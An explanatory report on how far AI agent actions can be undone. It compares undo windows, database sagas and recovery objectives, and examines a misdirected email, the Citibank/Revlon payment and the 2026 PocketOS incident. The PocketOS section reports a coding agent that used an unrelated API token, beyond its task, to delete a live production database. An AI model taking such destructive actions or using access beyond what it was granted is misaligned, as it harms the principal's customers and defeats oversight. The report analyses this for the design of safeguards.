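# Degrees of reversibility in AI agent actions: cost, time and the consent of others

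## What it means to undo an action, and why yes or no is too coarse

The reversibility of an AI agent's action is the extent to which people can undo it. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls tools, and then returns an answer or performs an action. A tool is any function that the agent's operators have connected to it, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment. A tool call is a request to run one of these functions with particular inputs, such as the address, subject line and text of an email to send. The model writes the request and ordinary software carries it out. The effect is then outside the model, in a database or someone's inbox, and only a further action can undo it.

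Ding and colleagues coded 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. They found that the field concentrates more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering when it goes wrong, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. Most principals want to approve some tool calls but not all of them, so deployers sort actions into tiers. An action tier is a class of actions that share one rule: act alone, act and notify, ask first, or never act alone. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that software governing agents needs more options than allowing or denying a request. Tallam proposes responses that include pausing, escalating to a human, narrowing the agent's powers, and rolling back an effect that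 has already happened, though rollback requires that someone be able to undo the effect.

Whether someone can undo an action usually determines whether an agent needs approval before taking it. Approval takes a person's attention every time, even when the agent is right. If a mistake is easy to undo, the principal can skip approval and repair the occasional error afterwards, but otherwise the check has to come first. This rule is sensible, but it treats reversibility as a yes-or-no question, and most actions don't fit either answer. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels for agent tools instead of two. They also warn against using reversibility as a measure of severity, since an action that someone can later put right may still do serious harm in the meantime.

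### Restoration and compensation

"Undo" can mean two things. One is restoration, which returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. For example, if an agent overwrites a private file, the owner can put back a saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition. It records exactly what the agent changed but doesn't give anyone the means to change it back.

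Even restoring the file can be complicated. If a colleague has edited it since the agent did, putting back the old copy returns the file to exactly how it was before the agent changed it, but also erases the colleague's work, which may have taken hours.

Compensation is a further action that leaves an acceptable, though not identical, state. For example, a shop cancels a mistaken order and refunds the price less a fee. Whether the result is acceptable depends on who is judging. Waghmare and Sufi have the principal accept the difference, and they add that a nominal refund doesn't show that all the consequences have limits. But a principal may be happy with a settlement that the other party to the transaction resents.

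### Sagas

Database engineers worked on compensation long before AI agents became a concern. If any part of an ordinary database transaction fails, the system discards the whole transaction, and other users never see a half-finished result. But a long job run this way holds database resources while shorter jobs wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job, which it called a saga, into a sequence of smaller transactions that can interleave with other people's. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

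The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern*, a newsletter article for programmers, works through an online order. Write T1 for creating the order, T2 for reserving the stock, T3 for charging the customer and T4 for scheduling the shipment, and write C1, C2 and so on for the steps that compensate them. If T4 fails, the system has run

T1, T2, T3

and it now runs

C3, C2, C1

that is, it refunds the customer, releases the stock and cancels the order. The compensating steps go backwards because later steps rest on earlier ones. Cancel the order first and there may be no order left against which to issue the refund.

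The drawback of this approach is that other people can see the intermediate states. The customer's statement shows a charge for a while, and another shopper who finds the last item reserved may buy it elsewhere. C2 makes the item available again but doesn't undo such a purchase. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, guidance for software developers, notes that compensation doesn't necessarily return data to its starting state. It also notes that a compensating step can itself fail, and recommends writing each one so that repeating it does no damage.

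The fifth step in the newsletter's saga, a confirmation email, has no compensating step. The omission is harmless there because the email goes out last, so no later failure can require withdrawing it. When an agent sends an email in the middle of a task, a later step can still fail and create a need to withdraw it.

A larger difference is that a saga starts compensating when the software registers that a step has failed, whereas an agent's mistake is often a step that succeeded. For example, a payment may go through to the wrong account without producing an error message. The programmer of a saga has also written every compensating step in advance. An agent picks its steps as it goes, and for some of them nobody may have considered how to compensate.

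### What there is to measure

Seven quantities describe how hard a given undo is.

| Quantity | Meaning | Expressed in |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal cost | The money, labour and lost work that go into undoing an action, whether or not the attempt succeeds | Money |
| Detection delay | The time from the action until someone notices that it was a mistake | Time |
| Time to restore | The time from noticing the mistake until the earlier state, or an accepted substitute, is back | Time |
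| Interim harm | Harm that occurs between the action and its reversal | Money, where a price makes sense |
| Residue | What stays changed after a reversal that counts as successful | A description, sometimes a sum |
| Undo window | The period after an action during which a given way of undoing it still works | Time, separately for each way |
| Third-party cooperation | Consent or work that must come from someone outside the principal's control before a reversal can happen | Who must agree, and whether they already have |

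Two relations between them matter straight away. A way of undoing something is of use only if the detection delay is shorter than its undo window. And the wrong state lasts for the detection delay plus the time to restore, so if harm builds up at a steady rate,

interim harm = rate of harm × (detection delay + time to restore).

Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop that takes ten orders an hour, and the shop loses €4 on each. Someone notices after six hours and takes six minutes to correct the price. The interim harm is 10 × €4 × 6.1 hours, or €244, and the reversal cost is six minutes of a clerk's time. A yes-or-no test correctly classes the action as fully reversible, but it doesn't measure the loss, about 98% of which built up before anyone noticed the error. This calculation assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, which is a poor assumption for some actions. When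 an agent discloses a secret, for example, nearly all the harm may come at the moment someone reads it.

Reversal cost and interim harm are easily confused but should be kept separate. Reversal cost is what the principal spends on the repair, and a failed repair can cost as much as a successful one. Interim harm builds up whether or not anyone attempts a repair. Residue is distinct from both. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, points out that when a bank reverses a transfer, the record shows two transfers, one made in error and one to compensate for it. Most account holders won't mind that residue.

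IT departments have long had measures for two of these things. NIST, the US standards agency, defines them in its contingency planning guide for federal information systems. The *recovery time objective* is the longest that a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. The *recovery point objective* is the moment before the disruption to which the organisation can bring its data back, given its most recent backup. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and a fault destroys the data at 4 p.m., recovery brings back the data of 2 a.m., and fourteen hours of entries are gone. (The glossary entry, NIST's *RPO*, has the point to which data "must" return where the guide has "can". The one is a requirement and the other a fact about the backups, and an organisation would do well to know both.)

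The first objective, the recovery time objective, limits how long restoration can take, and the second concerns lost work. Both are based on what the organisation can tolerate. In the guide's hypothetical example, the organisation can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 hours without preparing a certain report. The recovery time objective must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because people still need time to work through the backlog once the system is running again.

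NIST also treats recovery as something an organisation buys. A mirrored system takes over almost at once but is expensive to maintain, while tape backup is cheap but slow. A longer outage also costs more than a short one. The guide plots the cost of recovery and the cost of disruption against the length of the disruption, and puts the best choice where the two curves cross. The total cost is lowest where one curve falls as fast as the other rises, which need not be the crossing point, but the underlying idea is right and applies to agents too. How reversible a mistake is depends partly on what someone paid for beforehand.

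These objectives leave out detection delay. People tend to notice an outage because it stops their work, but after an agent makes a wrong entry, the system runs normally and people keep adding correct entries on top of it. Each hour the error goes unnoticed adds an hour of good work that a full restore would erase. If it goes unnoticed for long enough, the organisation may no longer have a backup from before the error.

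### One email to the wrong client

Suppose an agent at a design firm writes a price quote for one client and sends it to another, copying two colleagues at the firm. What would it take to undo that?

A Gmail user can cancel an email with one click for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after pressing send, depending on the period chosen in the settings, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that the program waits before sending, so cancelling stops a message that has not yet left. All three conditions for restoration therefore hold: the draft is intact, the sender needs nobody's help, and no outsider has seen the message. Once the period ends, the email cannot be recalled, as the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* explains for the university's own Gmail users.

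An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before the window closes. A person who regrets an email as they press "send" notices within three seconds. If someone reviews the agent's work at the end of the day, the detection delay is several hours, and a thirty-second undo window is useless. The firm could hold all of the agent's outgoing mail for an hour, but then every correct message would also go out an hour late.

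Suppose the firm uses Microsoft's Exchange Online instead, and somebody notices after lunch. The sender can ask the system to recall the message, or delete it from the recipients' mailboxes. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older feature (the same post also says about 50%), based on use by Microsoft's own employees. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online* gives a default age limit of 365 days, which administrators can set anywhere from five minutes to ten years.

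The recall mostly takes care of the two colleagues. The system can delete a message even after someone has read it. By default it does so silently, though Microsoft has since let administrators turn on notices to recipients. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours. But it doesn't delete a copy that a colleague forwarded by hand, and Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* adds that a recalled message remains available for legal discovery if the mailbox is on legal hold. A recall counts as a success when the message is gone from the mailbox, even though a colleague who read the quotation at noon still knows what was in it.

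The client's copy is the one that matters, but until this year the design firm could recall messages only within its own organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), a notice from July, announced an extension to other organisations, and Microsoft (2026) listed it as rolling out in August. The feature is off by default, and it works only if the client's administrators have turned it on and added the firm to a list of trusted senders. This form of third-party consent is unusual because an administrator gives it in advance, without knowing about the particular message. If the client has already given it, the firm can delete the quotation without asking again. Few companies will probably give a supplier the power to remove their mail.

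Without that consent, the firm can only ask the client to delete the message. Enterprise Integration Patterns describes a paper version of this case, in which a letter already in the mailbox will arrive, but the sender can phone the customer and ask them to ignore it. Such a request is a fairly weak form of compensation. The call takes a few minutes and causes some embarrassment. The firm can make it at any time, but it does less good the longer the client has had to read the quotation or pass it on. The client may agree but forget to delete the message, or may delete it but remember the price, and the firm can't check which. If the client refuses, the firm's effort achieves nothing. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deletion does not undo disclosure.

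The same tool call was easy to undo twenty seconds after it ran. By the afternoon, undoing it depended on a setting in another company's mail system or, failing that, on a stranger's goodwill. The content matters too. If the agent had sent the wrong client an invitation to lunch, the disclosure would have been just as permanent, but nobody would have cared. A rule that classifies sending email as irreversible requires approval for both messages, while one that classifies it as reversible because a recall button exists allows both without approval.

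An agent typically has little of this information when it acts. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi observe that these hints do not directly specify an inverse action, who has the authority to restore what was changed, what compensation would cost, or how long the action can still be undone. Under the MCP specification, users should not trust the hints unless they trust the source.

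Some of the missing facts can be found in advance. The cancellation period is a setting, and the firm can ask the client's administrators whether they have listed it. A company can time a practice restore from backup to get a fair estimate of the time to restore and part of the reversal cost, though it can't rehearse a stranger's answer to a request. Detection delay depends on who checks, and interim harm on what other people do before then, so for any single action both are guesses, perhaps informed ones if the company has kept records of past mistakes. Before letting an agent take an action alone, the principal should establish which of these quantities anyone can know beforehand and how far off the estimates are likely to be.

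## A deleted database that only the hosting company could restore: PocketOS, April 2026

Car rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database, and for at least the next thirty hours nobody at PocketOS knew whether anyone could recover the data. The hosting company eventually restored the database, and the work took about half an hour.

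### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent was Cursor, a coding program running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the company's cloud host, Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to send commands to Railway. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

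The agent sent one command, volumeDelete, and Railway's software carried it out without requiring confirmation. This took nine seconds. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, it also held PocketOS's backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself.

Crane and Railway disagree about what Railway's tokens can do. Crane writes that every token has full powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that work only within one workspace or one project, and concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be correct, because part of Crane's complaint was that no token could allow one operation, such as changing a domain, while forbidding another, such as deletion, and Abdelwahab doesn't list such a token.

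When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule in its instructions against destructive or irreversible commands. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, so the confession is weak evidence of what went wrong. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade destructive or irreversible *git* commands (git is a program developers use to keep versions of their code). The agent sent its command to Railway's API instead, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting the company's database.

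### Two days of waiting

Crane noticed the mistake quickly and within ten minutes had written publicly on X to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions. Cooper replied that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway was still investigating and couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore the database.

PocketOS meanwhile restored the newest backup it could find, which put its recovery point, in the terms of NIST's guide, three months in the past. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe's payment records.

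A support contract might have shortened the wait. Railway promises its Business Class customers that it will acknowledge an outage within an hour at any time of day, though acknowledging an outage doesn't restore a database. Crane's post doesn't say which plan PocketOS had.

The data came back on Sunday 26 April or Monday 27 April, depending on the source. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), dates Crane's announcement to Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, and Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) also gives Monday. The difference is probably due to time zones, since late Sunday evening in America is already Monday in Europe. Leib and Euronews count the days from Saturday,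 when Crane published his post, but the deletion happened on Friday, about two days before the data came back.

Crane said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out" and had the data restored within 30 minutes, and Cooper likewise told ABC News that his team needed 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's later account of when Cooper found out, and with the post's own complaint that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. Perhaps Cooper saw the early message without realising that Crane was still waiting for an answer. The 30 minutes exclude the two days before the two men connected, and may also exclude useful work if Railway's investigation had located the right copy by then.

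### What came back, and from where

Reports of the recovery differ, mostly because there were two restorations. PocketOS restored its old backup by Saturday, and Railway recovered the recent data a day or so later. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* is unusual in describing both. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, fits the situation on Saturday, when only the old backup had been restored, better than the situation on Monday.

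| Account | Date in 2026 | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Crane, first post | 25 April | A backup three months old; everything since then missing |
| Crane's announcement, in Tom's Hardware | 26 or 27 April | "The data", recovered by Railway |
| OECD | 27 April | "Significant data loss" |
| Abdelwahab, for Railway | 28 April | All of the customer's data |
| Cooper, in Leib | 29 April | PocketOS's backups, 30 minutes after contact |
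| Tom's Hardware, in its own words | 28 April or later | The deleted data, "apparently in full" |
| Computing | Undated | The old backup first, then Railway's recovery after two days |

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Railway recovered the "more recent" data, which fits this sequence. The thirty hours also changed meaning as the story spread. In Crane's post, thirty hours had passed without an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Computing and the OECD entry both report a thirty-hour outage. A count of irreversible losses based on the OECD summary would wrongly include this one.

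It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as a hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. But Abdelwahab also writes that the agent's command made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the control panel, which suggests that they still existed. A later reply on Railway's forum mentions only "a snapshot". The difference matters to other customers because they can set up their own backups but can only ask Railway to use a disaster backup.

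At least one customer asked Railway for help recovering data and got none. In nouvic's forum thread *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, about data lost around 27 April, a business with more than 200 users asked whether Railway kept any infrastructure-level snapshots. The reply was that Railway offered none, and that the data couldn't be recovered without the customer's own backups. Perhaps Railway holds such copies but doesn't offer them as a service, or perhaps they didn't cover this kind of loss. Either way, a principal deciding what an agent may do shouldn't count on a copy that belongs to someone else unless that party has agreed in advance to use it.

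Both main witnesses had something at stake. Crane wrote while his business was in trouble, after contacting lawyers and before he knew the outcome. Railway's post also promotes its products for AI agents. Their accounts are most believable where they go against their own interests, as when Crane credits Railway with a fast repair or Abdelwahab admits that the API offered no way to undo a deletion. Neither account includes a statement from a rental firm, so nobody has checked the harm to these firms against their records.

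We can't tell from this incident how often agents delete databases or how often hosts restore them. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month. If Railway had restored the data on Friday afternoon, few people would have heard about the deletion, and there may be many others that were reversed quickly and got little notice. The publicity may also have helped to get the data back, and a customer with fewer readers might have waited longer.

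### Dividing up the loss

Detection took at most ten minutes, and recovery took about two days. If the restoration itself took 30 minutes, it was roughly 1% of the recovery time, and less than 2% even of the thirty hours that Crane documents. The rest of the time was spent finding out whether Railway could help and reaching someone who would restore the data.

Nearly all of PocketOS's loss came after the deletion was noticed, whereas in the earlier example of the wrong price in an online shop, most of the loss built up before anyone noticed the error. Closer supervision of the agent would therefore have saved PocketOS at most ten minutes, unless the supervisor had stopped the command before it ran. If Railway had begun the same half-hour repair as soon as Crane wrote, the data would have been back about 40 minutes after the deletion, still on Friday, and the rental firms would have had their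 records when customers came for their cars on Saturday.

The work of reversing the deletion fell largely on people who had no part in the mistake. Railway spent perhaps half an hour of staff time, plus whatever its investigation took. Crane lost at least a day. He writes that all of the rental firms were doing emergency manual work. Much of this work was re-creating bookings that Railway's recovery would restore, but it still counts as part of the reversal because nobody could tell the firms at the time that it would prove unnecessary. If Railway had promptly said that it could restore the data, but not until Sunday, the firms would have avoided some of this work.

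The interim harm occurred at the rental counters, where customers had to wait while staff worked out who they were. Crane doesn't say whether any of them left without a car. New subscribers to PocketOS had no accounts in the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them. The harm didn't build up at a steady rate, and a few hours without records on Saturday morning probably did more damage than the whole of Friday night. Neither Crane nor Railway estimated the harm in money.

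It is less clear how much damage remained after the recovery. Crane expected that matching Stripe's records to the database would take weeks, but he wrote this before the recovery, which should have restored most of the missing accounts. The recovery may also have created a smaller problem. By Saturday the rental firms were working with the three-month-old copy, and any bookings they entered there over the weekend can't have been in the data that Railway recovered, which dated from Friday or before. Somebody had to merge the two or lose the newer entries. "All their data", in Railway's account, could therefore mean everything the agent deleted but not the bookings entered that weekend.

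### The same command with a 48-hour undo window

Before the incident, Railway customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard, the website where they manage their services, had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes that there was "no way to undo it", but announces in the same post that Railway had undone it. The phrase is accurate only for PocketOS, the customer, which couldn't reverse the deletion itself. A label such as "irreversible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would have to reverse the action.

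Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. It now treats every such deletion as a *soft delete*, scheduling the data for erasure but keeping it for 48 hours, and it also delays deletion of the backups. Railway confirmed on its forum, in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the 48-hour grace period applies to the command the agent had used.

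Under the new rule, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left when he noticed the deletion, and could have cancelled it himself. The database might still have gone offline for some minutes. But he wouldn't have needed to reach anyone at Railway, because the company would in effect have consented beforehand, much as an email administrator does by switching on message recall for a trusted sender. The same model could have found the same token and sent the same command, but the mistake would have taken perhaps fifteen minutes to repair instead of two days. Delayed deletion is a general way to move an action into a less restrictive tier. The case also shows that a tier based only on a command's name can become outdated as soon as a supplier changes its software.

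A 48-hour recovery window helps only if someone notices the deletion within it. Crane did because the live database disappeared and his customers' software stopped working. If an agent deleted a seldom-used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday and a colleague looked for it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would have passed and the window would have closed.

The window also covers only one way of losing data. Some time after Railway published its post, another customer, docrocket-mad, lost the bookings, customer records and financial records of a working business. The cause, as the customer explains in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was a command run inside the business's Postgres database. DROP SCHEMA CASCADE removes a named group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer wrote to Railway about 20 minutes later, citing the PocketOS recovery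 and asking for the same help. Railway answered that the two cases were very different. In the PocketOS case someone had deleted a volume, which was an event in Railway's own infrastructure, but here the volume was intact and the database had run a valid command. Without backups, Railway could not reverse it.

The business suffered much the same kind of loss as PocketOS and took a similar time to detect it, but the command had gone to a different layer of the system. An agent with a database password can empty a database without calling volumeDelete, so a principal who relaxes the rules for "deleting data" because of the 48-hour window has relaxed them too far. The customer similarly complained that Railway's post had arguably given the impression of more protection than existed.

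Railway has since made this kind of loss easier to repair. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) adds commands for point-in-time recovery, which returns a Postgres database to its state at a chosen moment, such as 30 minutes ago. The reply to nouvic in the spring had said that Railway didn't offer this. The recovered data goes into a separate copy, so restoring it doesn't erase work done since the mistake, but someone still has to combine the copy with the current database. Recovery can only go back to moments that the customer's archive covers.

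### A season of television with no working backup

In October 2026 a Swedish television production lost work that no hosting company could restore. Örn (2026), summarising a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, wrote in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted all of it. The newspaper's sources put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

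TV4 later denied that an agent was responsible. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error and a failed backup and found that no AI was involved. The claim that an agent deleted the files rests on unnamed sources, and TV4 has an interest in the matter. It would be unwise to count the case as an agent's mistake, but repairing the damage takes the same work whoever deleted the files.

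The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again. This report classes that as compensation, because a second edit is unlikely to match the first frame for frame. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, gives the planned premiere as 22 November, five weeks after the news broke, and says every episode needs re-editing. TV4 has moved the launch to 2027, a delay of at least 40 days.

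PocketOS's loss was easy to repair, but the company couldn't start the repair without Railway. The editors in Sweden could start without waiting for anyone to find a hidden copy, but they had to do the work again. Under a yes-or-no test, both losses count as reversible. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, in a way applied the same test when she told *Aftonbladet* that it was "no problem" because the raw material was still there, though of course they would lose time.

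## A mistaken payment that the recipients would not return: Citibank and Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 the American bank Citibank accidentally sent several hundred lenders nearly $900 million of its own money, and many of them refused to return it. Citibank needed all of these lenders to help undo its mistake, whereas PocketOS had needed help from only one company, which gave it. The case involved no AI, but two courts recorded the attempted reversal in unusual detail, with times taken from emails and chat messages. The appeal decision, the Second Circuit's *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), takes most of its facts almost word for word from the trial judge, Jesse Furman.

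### Three approvals and a warning

In 2016 a group of lenders gave Revlon, the cosmetics company, a $1.8 billion loan due in September 2023. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 a few of the lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a newer one. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up so far, $7.8 million in total.

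Citibank made such payments with a program called Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to enter this one was to record the whole loan as paid off while diverting the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank. By default, Flexcube wired every payment out. To override the default, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but they entered it only in PRINCIPAL.

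Three people had to approve the transaction. One entered it, another checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that the one field was enough. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to continue. The warning didn't include an amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the employee clicked yes.

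Railway's API deleted PocketOS's database without requiring any confirmation. Several people approved Citibank's payment, but they all had the same wrong belief about the software. Requiring an agent to ask first can fail in the same way if the approver sees the agent's description of an action and not its actual effect. A warning that $901.7 million was about to leave the bank would probably have stopped the payment.

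The money went out at about 6 p.m. The employee who had clicked yes found the error at around nine the next morning, while comparing the previous day's payments with what the bank had expected. His colleagues at first blamed a software fault. Citibank first asked for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., some twenty hours after the payment.

### Who returned the money

Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten managers acting for another 126 lenders refused, and kept about $500 million. (The Second Circuit also gives the debt owed to these 126 lenders as $558.6 million, which is hard to square with the other figures.)

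The managers who refused had a strong financial reason to keep the money. Investors thought Revlon was insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender owed $10 million could have sold its claim for $2 million to $3 million, and now had $10 million in cash. Together, the 126 lenders would have given up $350 million to $400 million by returning the $500 million.

They were also in a dispute with Citibank. Nine of the ten managers had authorised a lawsuit accusing Revlon and Citibank of improperly removing collateral that secured the loan. By coincidence, their representative filed it at 2:06 p.m. on 12 August, nineteen minutes before Citibank sent its first request.

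But the lenders who returned the money gave up just as much per dollar, and the court didn't explain why they behaved differently. Perhaps they valued their relations with Citibank, or expected to lose in court. A recipient's gain from a mistake is evidence of how it will respond to a request to return the money, but a prediction based on that gain would have been wrong for most of the lenders.

Six of the ten managers learned of the payment only when Citibank asked for it back. Four already knew. An employee at one of them, Allstate, had asked colleagues whether it could be a mistake, though she later testified that she meant a mistake in the report of the money's arrival. Another, Symphony, had told a custodian to record the loan as repaid, and it told its custodians not to comply with Citibank's request. None of the ten called Citibank or Revlon to ask what the payment was for.

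### Whether the lenders had to return it

The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, as Park (2022), one of the three appeal judges, wrote in a separate opinion in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*. In New York this holds even if the payer was careless. A recipient can refuse if it has relied on the payment and changed its position so much that returning the money would be unjust.

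The lenders relied on a different exception, called *discharge for value*. It applies when someone other than the debtor pays off a debt by mistake. The creditor may keep the money if it made no misrepresentation to obtain it and had no notice of the mistake. The reasoning is that the creditor has received only what the debtor owed it and should be able to treat the payment as final.

New York's highest court adopted this rule in 1991, in the case *Banque Worms*. A company, Spedley, owed money to the bank Banque Worms, which had demanded repayment. Spedley told its own bank to pay Banque Worms, then told it to pay someone else instead. Spedley's bank sent nearly $2 million to Banque Worms anyway, and Banque Worms was allowed to keep it.

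In February 2021 Furman ruled that Revlon's lenders could keep their money too. They were creditors, they had misled nobody, and each had received what Revlon owed it, to the penny. Furman thought the lenders could reasonably conclude from the exact match that Revlon had meant to repay the loan, because the alternative was that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made an unprecedented error of nearly $1 billion. The size of the error therefore helped the lenders' case by making an error seem less likely.

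In September 2022 the Second Circuit reversed the decision, for two separate reasons. One concerned notice. Furman had given weight to the lenders' honest and reasonable belief that the payment was genuine. The appeals court held that this was the wrong test. Under New York law, a recipient has notice if it knows facts that would lead a prudent person to inquire, and if a reasonable inquiry would reveal the mistake. Revlon's lenders had no incentive to inquire, since they could only lose by learning the truth. So the court imagined an investor who would suffer an avoidable loss if the payment proved to be a mistake, and found four facts that should have worried such a person:

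- Citibank had given no advance notice of a repayment, though the loan agreement required it.
- The lenders themselves believed that Revlon was insolvent, by as much as $1.71 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back at least some of the debt on the market at a fraction of its face value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an elaborate offer to other creditors to avoid having to repay this loan early.

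Furman had considered most of these warning signs and found them weak. Revlon had raised money that spring despite its troubles, for example, and it had a billionaire owner who might have helped. The appeals court answered that Revlon had pledged much of its property to raise that money, which made it harder to borrow again. The court accepted that some facts suggested a genuine repayment, but it found the doubts serious enough to justify a phone call to Citibank, which would have settled the matter.

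The other reason was that the loan wasn't due for three more years. Unlike Banque Worms, Revlon's lenders weren't entitled to the money on the day it arrived, so the exception didn't cover them even if they had no notice. The lenders objected that creditors would then be unsure whether they could keep any early repayment. The court replied that New York law values finality but has never put it above everything else.

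The due date is the more useful of these two tests for judging in advance how reversible a payment is. Anyone can look it up in the contract, whereas judges disagreed about what the lenders should have suspected. Suppose an accounting firm's agent uses the firm's own money to pay a client's overdue debt after the client has cancelled the instruction. Under *Banque Worms*, a creditor with no notice of the mistake could keep the money. If the agent had made the same payment a year before the debt was due, the firm would have a legal right to recover it.

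All three appeal judges agreed that Citibank should win, but they disagreed about how obvious this was. Pierre Leval, who wrote the main opinion, said that he and a colleague had first planned to refer the question to New York's highest court, but decided against it mainly because a referral usually adds at least a year. He also took the blame for the delay in the judgment. In August 2020 Citibank's lawyers could probably have told the bank that it had a good case, but not how long the courts would take to decide it.

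### What two years without the money cost

From the payment on 11 August 2020 to the appeal decision on 8 September 2022 is 758 days. If we assume simple interest of 3% a year on the $500 million, the delay cost Citibank

$500 million × 0.03 × 758/365 = $31.2 million.

The estimated loss is $10.4 million at 1% interest and $51.9 million at 5%. Short-term interest rates in the United States were close to zero for most of this period, so 3% is nearer to what a bank might earn by lending than to what it could earn safely. If the money earned interest in the lenders' accounts and Citibank later received that interest, the loss was smaller. But the appeal decision sent the case back to Furman and kept the funds frozen until a court made a ruling that nobody appealed, so Citibank was without the money for at least 758 days.

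The lenders who cooperated cost Citibank far less. If they returned their $385 million after a week, which is a guess, Citibank lost about $220,000 in interest at 3%. The returned and withheld sums were similar in size and left the bank in the same transaction, so the more than hundredfold difference in cost comes from how the recipients responded.

Detection took about 15 hours, less than 0.1% of the 758 days. As with PocketOS, noticing the mistake sooner would have saved very little unless someone had caught it before the payment left the bank. If Citibank had held the wires overnight and included them in the morning's check, it could have cancelled them without asking any lender, though the interest payment would have arrived a day late.

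Besides losing interest, Citibank had to pay lawyers for three lawsuits, a trial and an appeal, which are reversal costs. The court's opinion doesn't give the amount of these fees. For the nineteen months between the two decisions, Citibank had paid for a trial but recovered nothing from the ten managers.

Citibank sued quickly. It filed the first lawsuit on 17 August 2020, six days after the payment, and the others by 20 August. Furman promptly ordered the managers not to move the money, and they later agreed to extend the order until the trial. Without the order, the managers could have passed the money on to their investors, and Citibank might have had to pursue hundreds of people for repayment even after winning in 2022.

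### Asking a bank to recall a payment

People who send money to the wrong account usually ask their bank to recall the payment rather than go to a federal appeals court. To recall it, their bank asks the receiving bank to send the money back.

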